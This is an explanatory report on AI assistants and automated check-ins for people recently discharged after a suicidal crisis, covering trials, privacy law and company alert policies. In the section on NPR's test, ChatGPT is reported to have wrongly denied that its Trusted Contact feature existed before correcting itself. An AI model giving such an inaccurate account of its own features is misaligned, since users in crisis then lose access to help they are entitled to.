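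The assistant should press harder for human help when the danger is greater. If a user intends to act today, it should keep returning to human help and vary what it suggests, such as texting if they won't call, or sitting with a neighbour if they won't do either. If a user has passive thoughts and an appointment in two days, the assistant can accept their first refusal to contact a hotline and turn to the appointment. In either case, it makes sense to ask why the user refused before suggesting something else.

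### Asking what stands in the way

Nepal and colleagues suggest borrowing from gatekeeper training, which teaches members of the public to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them to it. Much of the persuasion involves finding out what puts the person off and addressing it. Researchers have tested automated versions of this step, with mixed results.

The most encouraging trial took place on the app Koko. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services, and the app then asked half of them how likely they were to use one. Those who said they were not very likely to could choose from a menu of common reasons and read a short response to each. Hours later, 48.9% of the half who were asked said they had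 used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others.

Only 41% of participants answered the follow-up questions. If everyone who didn't answer had used no service, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%, meaning one more person would use a service for roughly every 23 people the app asked. That benefit is modest, but the step requires very little. The results rely on users' own reports, and one of the researchers co-founded Koko.

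A Dutch trial of the same idea found no such effect (Van der Burgt, 2024, *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*). It included 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who were not very likely to contact the national helpline. Half received a message tailored to their reason for not contacting it, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The rest received general advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of the tailored-message group and 35.7% of the general-advice group clicked through to the helpline. The tailored-message group did rate themselves as more likely to make contact later (2.78 against 2.55 on a five-point scale).

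The two results may be compatible, because both Dutch groups had to say why they didn't want to talk to a counsellor. The trial therefore tested the tailored answer, not the question. About a third of each group clicked through, whereas fewer than 10% of people who take the helpline's ordinary self-test go on to its contact page. This comparison is rough, because the trial used a more prominent link and attracted volunteers. In the Koko trial, it also made no detectable difference which responses people read or how many, so being asked the question may matter more than the answer.

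The third study is the most discouraging. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, followed 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks. Their tool appeared whenever someone rated their suicidal intent above 1 out of 10. It appeared 221 times, and participants responded 87% of the time, but none reported using a crisis service afterwards. With such a low threshold, many of them may not have needed a crisis line at that moment, and the study had no comparison group. Still, the result fits a broader pattern that Nepal and colleagues describe, in which help-seeking programmes improve people's attitudes but, on average, not their behaviour.

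All three tools offered fixed menus and steered people towards crisis services. An assistant can respond to the reason a user gives in their own words and help address it, though no trial has yet shown that this works better. The table lists the reasons that Koko's reluctant users chose, with the share who chose each one (they could choose several), and suggests what an assistant might do in response.

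| Reason | Share | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| "I just want to chat" | 53% | Keep talking, and ask whether there is a friend who would also be good to talk to |
| Fear that someone will call the police | 43% | Explain when the service involves emergency services, without promising that it never will |
| Thoughts feel too intense to share | 31% | Explain that counsellors hear such thoughts often, and help the user write a first sentence |
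| Distrust of professionals | 20% | Ask what happened before, and look for another clinician or a peer group |
| No phone | 14% | Find a service that offers online chat, or a walk-in clinic |

In the Dutch trial, the most common reason was that people didn't think their problems were serious enough. If someone just out of hospital feels this way, the assistant can explain that follow-up exists because the weeks after discharge are risky for everyone, so they don't have to be in crisis to use it.

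Feeling like a burden is harder to address. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe others would be better off without them. She isn't sure that a chatbot can help someone overcome that belief. An assistant can help the user contact one person despite the belief, but it shouldn't expect to argue them out of it.

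### Appointments, messages and missed visits

The evidence for practical help with follow-up care comes from programmes run by people. In both the Veterans Affairs study and the 2011 trial with young emergency patients, patients who got this help were more likely to attend. An assistant can offer some of the same help, but it can't phone the patient's ward or vouch for a clinician it doesn't know.

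Before an appointment, the assistant can help the user decide what to bring up first, because appointments are short and people often leave the hardest subject until the last minute. It might ask what has changed since discharge, whether they have missed any tablets, and what they would least like the psychiatrist to ask about. The answer to the last question is probably what they should bring up first. If the user has discussed their suicidal thoughts only with the assistant, they could show the clinician part of that conversation, which may be easier than saying it all again.

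Some people can write what they can't say. For a user in Rottenberg's position, with a therapist who doesn't know about the suicidal thoughts, the assistant could offer a draft such as this:

"There's something I haven't managed to tell you. I've been having thoughts of suicide. Could you ask me about it at the start on Thursday?"

Before helping with a message to a therapist, the assistant should ask whether the user is in danger now, because the therapist may not read it until the next morning. The user should edit the draft until it sounds like them, and decide whether to send it. In a later conversation, the assistant should ask whether the therapist replied. If not, the user may take the silence as proof that nobody cares, when the therapist may just not check messages at weekends.

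This kind of help is useful after a missed visit, because the only obstacle may be embarrassment, as it was for some of Motto's patients. An assistant can find the clinic's number and opening hours and give the user a sentence to start with: "I missed my appointment on Tuesday and I'd like another one, please." The user doesn't need to explain or apologise. If the clinic has closed the case, the assistant can help the user ask how to be seen again and who can help in the meantime. Some assistants can also fill in an online booking form, but they should show the user the details before submitting it.

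All of these steps still rely on the user to make contact. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that she would like AI companies to work with services such as 988 so that a trained person could join the conversation. The user could then accept help without starting again with a stranger on the phone. This arrangement would require enough trained staff to respond to a very large number of conversations, many of them flagged by mistake.

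### What the law requires

Nepal and colleagues note that a California law, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. How far the law covers a general-purpose assistant depends on how it defines a companion chatbot. All 17 chatbots they tested already did what such laws require when a user first disclosed suicidal thoughts.

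Nepal and colleagues also point out that current laws don't specify what a chatbot should do when the user refuses the referral. A duty that begins when someone expresses suicidal thoughts also does little for a user who left hospital three weeks ago and mentions only that they have stopped going to the clinic. A company could meet that duty by giving a hotline number in the first reply, even if its assistant then agreed that the clinic wasn't worth the trouble.

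A law dictating how many times an assistant must repeat a referral would be premature, because nobody knows how much repetition helps. Nepal and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations and regulations examine what happens after a refusal. Regulators could start by requiring companies to test this for each new model and publish the results, since a new model may handle refusals worse than the one it replaces.

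## Check-ins started by software, and their limits

An assistant can help with a missed appointment only if the user opens it, and someone who has stopped going to the clinic may well have stopped opening the assistant too. Automated follow-up could still reach them. This is post-crisis contact that software starts or sends without a person writing each message. Its three designs differ most in what happens after the message arrives.

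| Design | What the person gets | If they reply that they are in danger | If they don't reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled messages | Fixed texts or emails on set days | An automatic reply with crisis numbers, or nothing | The next message arrives as planned |
| Staff-read check-ins | Questions or messages that invite an answer | A member of staff tries to reach them | Staff may call, if the programme has planned for it |
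| Assistant-led check-ins | An opening message from the assistant | The assistant answers at once, but perhaps nobody else finds out | The assistant tries again or stops |

### Messages on a fixed schedule

Nationwide Children's Hospital has sent scheduled messages to more than 1,700 young people. Thomas and colleagues describe how software sent each patient eight texts over four months: one the day after discharge, four weekly and three monthly. The texts paired supportive words with hopeful pictures and included information about crisis services. Patients who came back to the hospital got a different set of eight.

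Anyone who wrote back got an automatic reply that acknowledged the message and listed the crisis services again. The hospital received only the time of each text, whether it had arrived and whether the patient had opted out, so nobody there would have known if a teenager had answered "I don't feel safe tonight".

The final text linked to a four-question survey. Of those who answered, 83% said the texts had made them feel moderately to very hopeful, 88% felt moderately to very supported, 92% thought the texts would help their peers, and 86% wanted to keep getting them. The hospital's own summary, Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Youth Most at Risk for Suicide Feel Supported by “Caring Contacts”* (2024), gives these percentages but omits the response rate, which was 13% (264 of 1,961 surveys). The 219 patients who said they felt hopeful were therefore 11% of those asked, and the true share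 among all the patients asked could be anything from 11% to 98%.

Even a perfect response rate would not show that the texts prevented suicide attempts, because the survey didn't ask about attempts and the programme had no comparison group. The risk of suicide also falls over the first four months even without texts. Thomas and colleagues planned to check whether patients returned to the hospital less often, but patients who enrolled may differ from those who declined or had no phone. The best argument for the programme is its price, which was about $102,560 over 31 months, or roughly $57 for each patient who completed it. A new vendor offers other hospitals the same system for $2,500 plus $99 a month.

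*Implementation of caring contacts using patient feedback to reduce suicide‐related outcomes* (Steinberg, Amini and colleagues, 2024) describes a much smaller pilot at Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre in Toronto, which sent automated emails to 28 patients on days 2 and 7 after discharge. Twelve had dropped out by day 7. Of the 16 who gave feedback, 12 felt more hopeful about recovery and nine felt less alone, though six did not. Average scores for symptoms and for feeling trapped fell slightly, but not significantly. The pilot lost many patients and had no comparison group, so these changes are very weak evidence that the emails helped.

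The most promising result comes from texting parents instead of patients. *Building toward a text-based intervention for parents of suicidal adolescents* (Czyz, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2025) recruited 120 parents whose children had come to an emergency department with suicide risk concerns. It randomly assigned the parents to a control group or to six weeks of daily texts encouraging recommended steps to prevent suicide. Parents who got the texts took more of those steps than the control group, and their children's rate of suicide attempts over 12 weeks was 77% lower.

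The confidence interval for that reduction runs from 4% to 94%, and the analysis was exploratory, so the true effect could be small or absent. Texting parents is still a sensible idea, because a parent who reads the message can check on a teenager who would never have answered one.

### Check-ins that staff read

Ryberg and colleagues show how much work it takes to read the replies. They asked Norwegian patients to answer five short surveys a day. Every morning, the team read the previous day's surveys and contacted anyone who had sent none or whose answers suggested severe suicidal thoughts or a sudden worsening. The team could then advise the patient to call their therapist or, if the patient agreed, inform the therapist directly. This was manageable with 36 patients, but those patients completed only about 60% of the surveys, and six others had withdrawn before discharge because the study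 seemed too demanding.

Recognizing a worrying reply is also easier than reaching the person who sent it. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a study of Sona, a mental health chatbot with clinicians on call. The participants came from online research panels, not hospitals. The clinicians received an alert if someone reported suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire or, in the second phase, if a language model detected them in a conversation. In a separate test, the model flagged all 58 conversations that involved active suicidal ideation and wrongly flagged two of 309 others.

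Clinicians started trying to reach people an average of about 11 minutes after an alert. In the first phase, they reached 25 of 81 people. In the second, after adding text messages, they reached 73 of 172. The other 99 (58%) never spoke or wrote to a clinician, but 55 of them kept talking to the chatbot, with a median of five more conversations. Glasner and colleagues rightly call this "an engagement measure only", because it doesn't show that anyone was safe.

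One person did not answer calls, emails or texts after the first alert. A month later, they replied to a text and described current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. The clinician asked the county crisis service to arrange a welfare check, and police found the person, who denied any intent and stayed at home. Without the second questionnaire and the text, the clinicians might never have learned of the danger.

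Other programmes have been better at reaching people. In *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior*, a study of a trial of an app for body dysmorphic disorder, clinicians followed up 12 alerts by phone and reached the participant within hours in all but one case. The participants may have been unusually easy to reach, because they had joined a treatment trial and the clinicians judged everyone they reached to be at low risk.

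### Apps and chatbots that work alone

No published trial appears to have tested a general-purpose assistant that starts conversations with people after discharge. The nearest randomised evidence is on an app that delivers a scripted course of therapy. In *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk*, Bryan, Simon and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 339 patients on six US psychiatric units to one of two apps. One used a chatbot, videos and actors to teach skills from a proven therapy for suicidal patients over 12 lessons. The control app offered safety planning and general information. After discharge, patients used their app as much as they liked.

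| | Therapy app | Control app |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 168 | 171 |
| Average lessons completed, out of 12 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Completed all 12 lessons | 12.5% | 31.0% |
| Patients with follow-up data | 127 | 139 |
| Attempted suicide | 20 (15.7%) | 11 (7.9%) |
| Adverse events | 198 | 200 |
| Adverse events possibly or definitely linked to the app | 5 | 5 |

The researchers stopped the trial early because the first planned analysis showed that the therapy app was very unlikely to prove better. The hazard ratio for a first suicide attempt was 2.01, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 4.19, so the trial does not establish that the app caused harm, but it shows no sign of benefit on the main outcome. The events possibly or definitely linked to the apps included one suicide attempt in each group. One patient in the control group died by suicide. Because the control app included safety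 planning, the trial also can't show how either app compares with no app.

Bryan and colleagues, some of whom work for the company behind the app, emphasise a more hopeful finding. Among patients who had attempted suicide before the study, the adjusted rate of repeat attempts was 58% lower with the therapy app. They had not planned this analysis, and it includes attempts that the person or someone else interrupted. The number of uninterrupted attempts was almost equal, with 17 in the therapy group and 16 in the other. The paper's figures also conflict, because 20 people in the therapy group are reported to have made at least one uninterrupted attempt, yet the group's total is 17. In *OTX-202 Smartphone App to Reduce Suicidal Ideation Among High-Risk Transition-Age Youth*, Bryan, Hay and colleagues (2026) have since tried the app with 59 young adults outside hospital, but without a comparison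 group.

Several studies of phone monitoring are planned or under way. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, describes a protocol in which a chatbot questions 100 patients five times a day for four weeks after discharge. *Deep phenotyping of suicidal ideation after discharge from psychiatric inpatient care* describes a similar plan for 200 patients, with video diaries. Both aim to predict or track suicidal thoughts, not to reduce them. *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect* describes a trial in Madrid that also tests support. All its patients answer phone surveys, and half also get an app with a safety plan, supportive messages and short exercises.

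### What silence means

In *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* (Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues, 2026), 16 people in Germany described more than six months of phone surveys after psychiatric discharge. They had answered 63% of the surveys in the first three weeks and 45% after that. Some said they had stopped answering during a crisis, or would stop if they had one. They might be too detached from reality, too narrowly focused, or determined not to let anyone intervene. But people also stop answering because they have lost their phone, started a job or grown tired of the questions.

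Statistical evidence on whether unanswered check-ins signal danger is mixed. In *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking*, Wang, Coppersmith and colleagues (2021) tried to predict which of 83 inpatients would attempt suicide in the month after discharge. Their best model had an AUC of 0.89, meaning it had an 89% chance of assigning a higher risk to a patient who later attempted suicide than to one who did not. Adding the share of surveys each patient had missed on the ward raised the AUC to 0.93. But only nine patients attempted suicide, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

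Two 2026 studies found no such link. In *Smartphone-Measured Sleep Health Risk Factors Detect Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors Among Adolescents*, young people who had a suicidal crisis missed no more weekly surveys than the others. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* reports that earlier suicidal thoughts did not predict missed surveys among psychotherapy outpatients.

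Even if people in danger are much less likely to answer, most silence will be harmless. Suppose 1,000 recently discharged people get a check-in and ten of them are in acute danger. If 80% of those ten don't answer, compared with 40% of the rest, the number of silent people is

10 × 0.8 + 990 × 0.4 = 8 + 396 = 404.

Only eight of the 404 people who didn't reply, or 2%, are in danger. Silence raises the estimated chance of danger from 1% to 2%, which justifies another message or perhaps a call, but not a police visit. Treating silence as a sign of recovery would be as wrong as sending the police. Silence is also no reason to give up on check-ins, because nobody notices the silence of people who don't get them.

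### Who is on the other end

When peer support workers in New Zealand revised a set of caring texts for *Text2whaiora after a suicide attempt*, they replaced "It was good to meet you yesterday" with a question about how the person was getting on. The new wording is kinder, but it also invites a reply and implies that somebody wants one. The peer workers wanted recipients to know who was sending the texts, how often they would come, how to stop them, and what would happen if someone wrote back.

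One man in Spangenberg's study attempted suicide twice while taking part. He said he had reported being highly suicidal in the surveys before each attempt. The researchers had told everyone at the start that nobody would monitor the answers. That was honest, but it meant nobody saw his clear warnings. Spangenberg and colleagues suggest that reading such answers and reaching out to the person might prevent an attempt.

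Coppersmith and colleagues point out that monitoring also carries a risk, because people who know staff will act may play down their suicidal thoughts or stop answering, though they describe the evidence for this as mixed. The man may have been so frank in his warnings because he knew that nobody would step in. A service has to choose between these risks, but it can avoid the worst combination, which is to ask how someone feels, leave the answer unread and let them think someone is reading it. A message shouldn't ask a question if nobody will read the replies.

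An assistant avoids part of this problem because it always replies. The danger is that the user feels they have told someone even though no person knows.

Some people will also find automated expressions of concern hollow. The Toronto emails came from an automated address but were signed "your care team", and one patient found their good wishes "rather empty and trite". Steinberg and colleagues reply that automated messages may help even when people recognise them as automated. They cite experiments in which people react emotionally when players they know to be computer-controlled leave them out of a game. This shows that software can affect people's feelings, but not that an automated message can make someone feel remembered.

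The German interviews are better evidence for automated contact. The surveys made some participants feel less alone, especially just after discharge, even though they knew that nobody was monitoring them. One, who couldn't find a therapist, drew comfort partly from the people behind the software, knowing that "somewhere out there are the people who developed it".

The strongest argument for automated check-ins is that patients often get no contact otherwise. An imperfect message with a working phone number may be the only one a patient receives. But a message isn't always better than none. Several people in Spangenberg's study said the surveys sometimes intensified or set off suicidal thoughts, usually for a few hours, although none said the surveys had led to suicidal behaviour. And a hospital that can send messages for $99 a month may find it easier to stop paying nurses to call, in which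 case the messages should be compared with nurses' calls rather than with no contact.

Check-ins from an AI company also raise a problem of motive. "How have you been since you got home?" is a kind question, but also an effective way to bring someone back to an app. A company that profits from use has a reason to keep sending check-ins when they no longer help the person, and to count every reply as a success.

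A check-in can help the person who receives it even if the company has a commercial motive for sending it. A pharmacy profits from reminding customers to collect their prescriptions, and the reminders help the customers too. But the company should judge its check-ins by whether people keep their appointments or talk to someone, not by how many conversations with the assistant follow. The message should also be useful to someone who never opens the app again, so it should include the clinic's number.

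### Conditions for an acceptable check-in

Check-in messages should go only to people who have agreed to receive them. A text about a suicide attempt can arrive at work or in front of friends, and in Germany the surveys comforted some people but distressed others. Asking permission means a programme reaches fewer people. Nationwide Children's enrolled fewer than half of its eligible patients, and 44% of the refusals were from families who preferred to discuss it later. Thomas and colleagues suspect that busy staff sometimes chose that option to save time. A hospital or assistant could reasonably ask once more in the first few days after the person returns home, then accept the answer.

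The person should also know the schedule and when it will end. Patients and former patients in Toronto wanted the first contact within a day or so of discharge and more frequent messages early on. In Germany, some people found the surveys a burden or an unwelcome reminder once they had improved. But the risk lasts well beyond four months, and in 2021 Nationwide Children's moved to 19 texts over a year. A sensible plan would start with frequent messages, space them out, and stop on a stated date within the year unless the person asks to continue. The last message should make clear that it is the last, so the person doesn't wonder why the messages stopped.

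Each message should state plainly who reads the replies. Several Sona users were surprised when a clinician called, even some who remembered the app's warning that this might happen. One suggested a separate page at sign-up, not a line buried in the terms of service. For a scheduled text, the whole explanation can fit in the message:

"This is an automatic message, number 3 of 8. You asked for these when you left hospital. Nobody reads replies. To talk to someone, call the clinic on the number below, or 988 at any time. Text STOP to end these messages."

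It is less warm than a caring letter, but nobody could mistake it for one.

Finally, a check-in should ask how someone is only if staff can act on the answer. In *Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment*, someone who rated their urge to kill themselves at 9 or 10 out of 10 immediately saw advice to seek help and a notice that staff would call within 12 hours. If staff couldn't get through within two hours of trying, they notified the person's emergency contact. *A methodological proof-of-concept of a data-driven, personalized, blended digital health intervention* describes a similar arrangement with a 24-hour limit. Both limits fit the advice of an expert panel, cited by Coppersmith and colleagues, to make contact as soon as possible and within 12 to 24 hours when the danger seems imminent. Many suicidal crises end long before those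 limits, so the message still needs to include a crisis number.

Staff also have to be available when people write. Sona's clinicians worked around the clock on weekdays but not at weekends. The company could schedule its questionnaires to fit those hours, and only about 1% of the questionnaire alerts came at a weekend. But people could confide in the chatbot at any time, and 16% of the alerts from conversations came at a weekend.

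A large AI company would face a daunting number of alerts. Sona's 650 users in the second phase set off 50 conversation alerts in 30 days. At that rate, 100,000 users would set off about 7,700 a month, or more than 250 a day, and people just out of hospital might well set off more. The company could pay for a team to handle them, or a hospital could use the company's software to run check-ins for its own patients.

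A company that does neither should not have its assistant ask recently discharged users how they are feeling, but it could still let them set their own reminders. Someone dreading Thursday's appointment could ask for a message on Wednesday evening with the time, address and clinic's number. Users would not mistake such a reminder for a person keeping watch, and it would be useful even if they never replied.

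## Privacy, and when to tell someone else

Anything an assistant stores about a psychiatric crisis can accidentally reach the wrong person. For example, a colleague might see the clinic's name in an appointment reminder on the user's phone. The company behind the assistant may also decide to tell someone because it believes the user is in danger.

### Why the record is so sensitive

A record of a psychiatric crisis can affect someone for years. An employer who learns of a stay on a psychiatric ward may pass the person over for promotion, which is hard to prove even where it is illegal. US health insurers can't turn people away for past illness, but life and disability insurers can generally ask about it. In a custody dispute, a former partner may cite the stay as evidence of unfitness and ask the court to order the release of chat logs. US federal courts protect what a patient tells a licensed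 psychotherapist, but that protection doesn't automatically extend to what someone tells a chatbot.

A record of a psychiatric crisis can also keep someone from crossing a border. In 2013, US border officers turned away a Canadian woman because of a hospital stay for depression the year before. Ontario's privacy commissioner later found that some police forces routinely entered suicide attempts in a database that US border officers could search. If an AI company sends police to a suicidal user, the visit may create the same kind of record.

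For many people, a private chat is most likely to be seen at home, on a tablet the whole family uses. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT has locked chats, which don't appear in the ordinary sidebar, search results or notifications. But locking a chat doesn't remove what ChatGPT had already remembered from it, so the hospital stay could still come up when someone else asks an unrelated question. A work account is also a poor place to discuss the subject, because the employer's rules on access and retention apply.

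### Which rules apply

In the US, legal protection for health information depends more on who holds it than on what it contains. HIPAA, the main health privacy law, applies to health plans, most hospitals and clinicians, and the companies that handle records for them. A ward that gave a patient's discharge date to a newspaper would violate HIPAA. If the patient types the same date into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA generally doesn't apply, because the chatbot's maker isn't treating the patient or working for anyone who is. Hospital records that a patient sends to an app of their choice usually lose HIPAA's protection too, although the hospital's copy keeps it.

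Memory is the feature an assistant would most need for continuity of care, but the HIPAA contracts that OpenAI offers healthcare organisations exclude its improved version of memory. OpenAI tells these customers not to enter patients' health information when using that version.

Consumers have to rely on more general laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads people about privacy. In 2023, it required the online counselling company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million, after alleging that it had promised to keep users' health information private and then shared it with advertising platforms. This kind of enforcement works best against broken promises, and protects people less when a company's privacy policy openly allows a use that few of them have read about.

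Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, covers health information held by ordinary companies. Companies need consent to collect more than a requested service requires, and people can have their data deleted and sue over violations. The act also covers health information that software infers from other data, so it would probably apply when a detector flags someone as suicidal, even if the flag is wrong.

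European law has a stricter default. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing health data unless an exception applies, and the most obvious exception for a chatbot is the user's explicit consent. People can also ask to see, correct and erase their data. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, partly because it lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data.

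The GDPR has an exception for protecting someone's life, but for health data it applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. A woman who types coherent messages may be in great danger and still be capable of consenting. A company that wants to alert her sister therefore has a much stronger legal basis if the woman agreed beforehand.

### What users can see, correct and delete

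To remove a hospital stay from ChatGPT, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat in which they first mentioned the stay, and any file or connected email that refers to it. Logs of a deleted memory may remain for up to 30 days. ChatGPT's memory summary can also omit details, so the stay may still be stored even if the summary doesn't mention it.

OpenAI says in another help article that it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless the user asks. That is a sensible default for someone who mentions a crisis in passing, but someone who wants help over the following months may need to ask ChatGPT to remember the discharge date. Even with this default, OpenAI warns on its main memory page that sensitive information can still appear in memory if users share it.

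OpenAI may use conversations on personal accounts to train its models unless the user turns this off. Even with this setting off, a thumbs up or thumbs down on one reply can make the whole conversation available for training. Someone in distress who rates a kind reply is unlikely to be thinking about that.

None of these controls clearly applies to safety summaries, the temporary notes about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI describes no way for users to read, correct or delete them, and doesn't say whether a data export includes them. A European user could try requesting them under the GDPR, because a note about an identifiable person's suicidal thoughts is almost certainly health data.

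Hiding the notes from users could stop someone who intends to harm themselves from deleting a note and then asking for details that ChatGPT would otherwise withhold. This protection is limited, because the same person could open a new account, and hiding the notes also prevents people from correcting mistakes in them. OpenAI could let users read a note and attach a correction but not erase the original, and it could publish the date on which notes expire.

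### How Trusted Contact works

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature passes on very little information, but several people learn something in the process. The table combines information from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

| Stage | What happens | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | The user names one adult in the settings and gives an email address, ideally with a phone number | OpenAI learns whom the user trusts |
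| Acceptance | The person has a week to accept, or the user has to choose again | The contact learns that the user wants this safeguard |
| Automated flag | Software detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern | No person knows yet |
| Notice | ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation themselves | The user learns of the flag |
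| Human review | Trained reviewers assess the conversation, with a target of under an hour | The reviewers learn what the user wrote |
| Alert | If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message | The contact learns that suicide came up in a worrying way, but sees no transcript |

The notice is the best part of the design. If the user then calls their sister, she hears the news from them and not from a company. OpenAI also promises not to send a conversation to reviewers for this purpose unless the user has seen the notice, so no user should find out only afterwards that a stranger has read their conversation.

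The notice also gives the user time to back out. They can remove their contact at any time, though OpenAI doesn't say whether doing so during the review would stop the alert. The review delays the alert, which matters in a short crisis, and the contact may be asleep when the message arrives.

The contact decides what happens next. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises them to ask plainly about suicide, listen, and offer to call a crisis line together. If they can't reach the user, they might try another person the user trusts, and they should call emergency services if they believe the danger is immediate. An alert can therefore lead to a police visit, or to a second relative learning of the crisis, even though OpenAI told only one person. OpenAI tells contacts they are not responsible for the user's safety. That is fair to them, but it also means nobody who receives the warning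 has a duty to act on it.

There is little outside evidence on how reliably the flags work. The closest is a test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, in which new teenage accounts failed to trigger alerts to parents. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the findings. The results may not carry over to adults, but anyone relying on Trusted Contact should assume it can miss a crisis.

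### NPR's test

In September 2026, NPR looked into how users find out about ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never heard about it from the app. When a producer opened a new account, the app asked her to choose a voice but didn't mention Trusted Contact. She asked about it aloud, and the chatbot at first said it had no such feature and suggested she was "thinking of another app". It corrected itself only after the reporter insisted.

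OpenAI told NPR that the feature was not yet available in voice mode. In typed conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up if it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. OpenAI described adoption as good but gave no numbers. The test used only one new account, and a typed question might have got a better answer. But anyone who prefers to speak to ChatGPT would have missed the feature, and a prompt that appears only when someone is in distress comes at a bad time, because they must then choose a contact and wait up to a week for that person to accept.

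Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, would prefer that ChatGPT offer it to all users before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside found the setup simple when she tried it, though she thought it might be harder for someone very upset. Members of her peer support groups had asked for something similar in focus groups earlier in the year. They wanted to name someone while they were "thinking clearly", for the times when suicidal thoughts became overwhelming.

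Jennifer Lockman, who runs the clinic in Alabama, was more doubtful. She said someone who feels like a burden and has never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may not want to choose someone to be told about them. She also pointed out that clinicians are trained to help patients choose the right contacts, which a settings page can't do. Even so, she saw the feature as another chance for human support.

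These views are compatible. Trusted Contact suits people like Whiteside's members, but those who confide only in ChatGPT may need an outside contact more.

### Other companies and the emergency services

Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced alerts for parents who supervise their teenager's Instagram account. Software flags chats, and staff read each flagged chat before any alert goes out. If the teenager's intent is unclear, staff alert the parent. Meta accepts that some of these alerts will be unnecessary.

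Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or teenager talking to its assistant seems to be at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 referrals worldwide in the previous year. Chats differ from posts written for an audience because the person may believe nobody else will read them.

OpenAI took the opposite position in 2025. It would consider telling police about an imminent threat to others, but it was not referring self-harm cases to them. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company gave privacy as its reason. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still describes notifying police about credible threats to other people and directing those at risk of self-harm to emergency help. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+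 Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether any involved suicide.

OpenAI treats teenagers differently from adults, putting their safety ahead of their privacy, so a parent can get an alert that the teenager didn't choose.

Anthropic leaves it to the user to contact a crisis service. Its protocol on suicide and self-harm describes a banner listing crisis services and software that detects possible risk. Anthropic has internal procedures for concerns that reach it in other ways, such as a report from a third party, but the protocol doesn't mention a nominated contact or a call to emergency services. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* adds that helplines receive nothing from the user's conversations. *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside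 its Gemini AI chatbot* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Gemini offers a one-touch card for reaching a hotline, and that the card stays on screen once the user has engaged with it.

Calling emergency services may be the only way to keep someone alive if they are about to attempt suicide and have nobody to nominate as a contact. But an AI company may not know where the user is, its reviewers may misread a few lines of text, and armed police can frighten or injure someone in distress.

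The number of users is also a serious obstacle. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that rate still holds, that is about 1.5 million people a week. Calling emergency services for one in 100 of them would mean 15,000 calls a week, nearly as many as Meta's total for a year. A company could make such calls only in the most extreme cases, and it would have to identify those from text alone.

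Legislators are considering stronger duties. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in June 2026, that would require chatbot services to intervene in a crisis. A bill analysis from the California State Assembly describes a more drastic proposal. If a user credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, a companion chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. This would get a person involved, but it would silence the chatbot just after the user had confided in it a second time. If the review took an hour, the user might well decide that being honest had been a mistake.

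### Whether people would stop talking

A warning system works only if people keep disclosing the signs it is meant to detect. Clinicians have long faced this problem because their confidentiality also has limits. For example, when a patient is in serious and imminent danger, HIPAA lets a US clinician tell someone who can help.

In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information* (1997), Ford and colleagues tested how much those limits matter by randomly assigning 562 Californian high-school students to hear different recordings of a visit to a doctor. About 47% of the students were willing to disclose sensitive information when the doctor promised some form of confidentiality, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention it. When the doctor promised confidentiality with no exceptions, 72% were willing to return for another visit,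 compared with 62% when the doctor explained the exceptions.

The students were imagining a visit, and most of them were presumably not suicidal, so the numbers may not apply to someone just out of hospital. Still, the trial suggests that explaining the limits puts off some people, but far from all.

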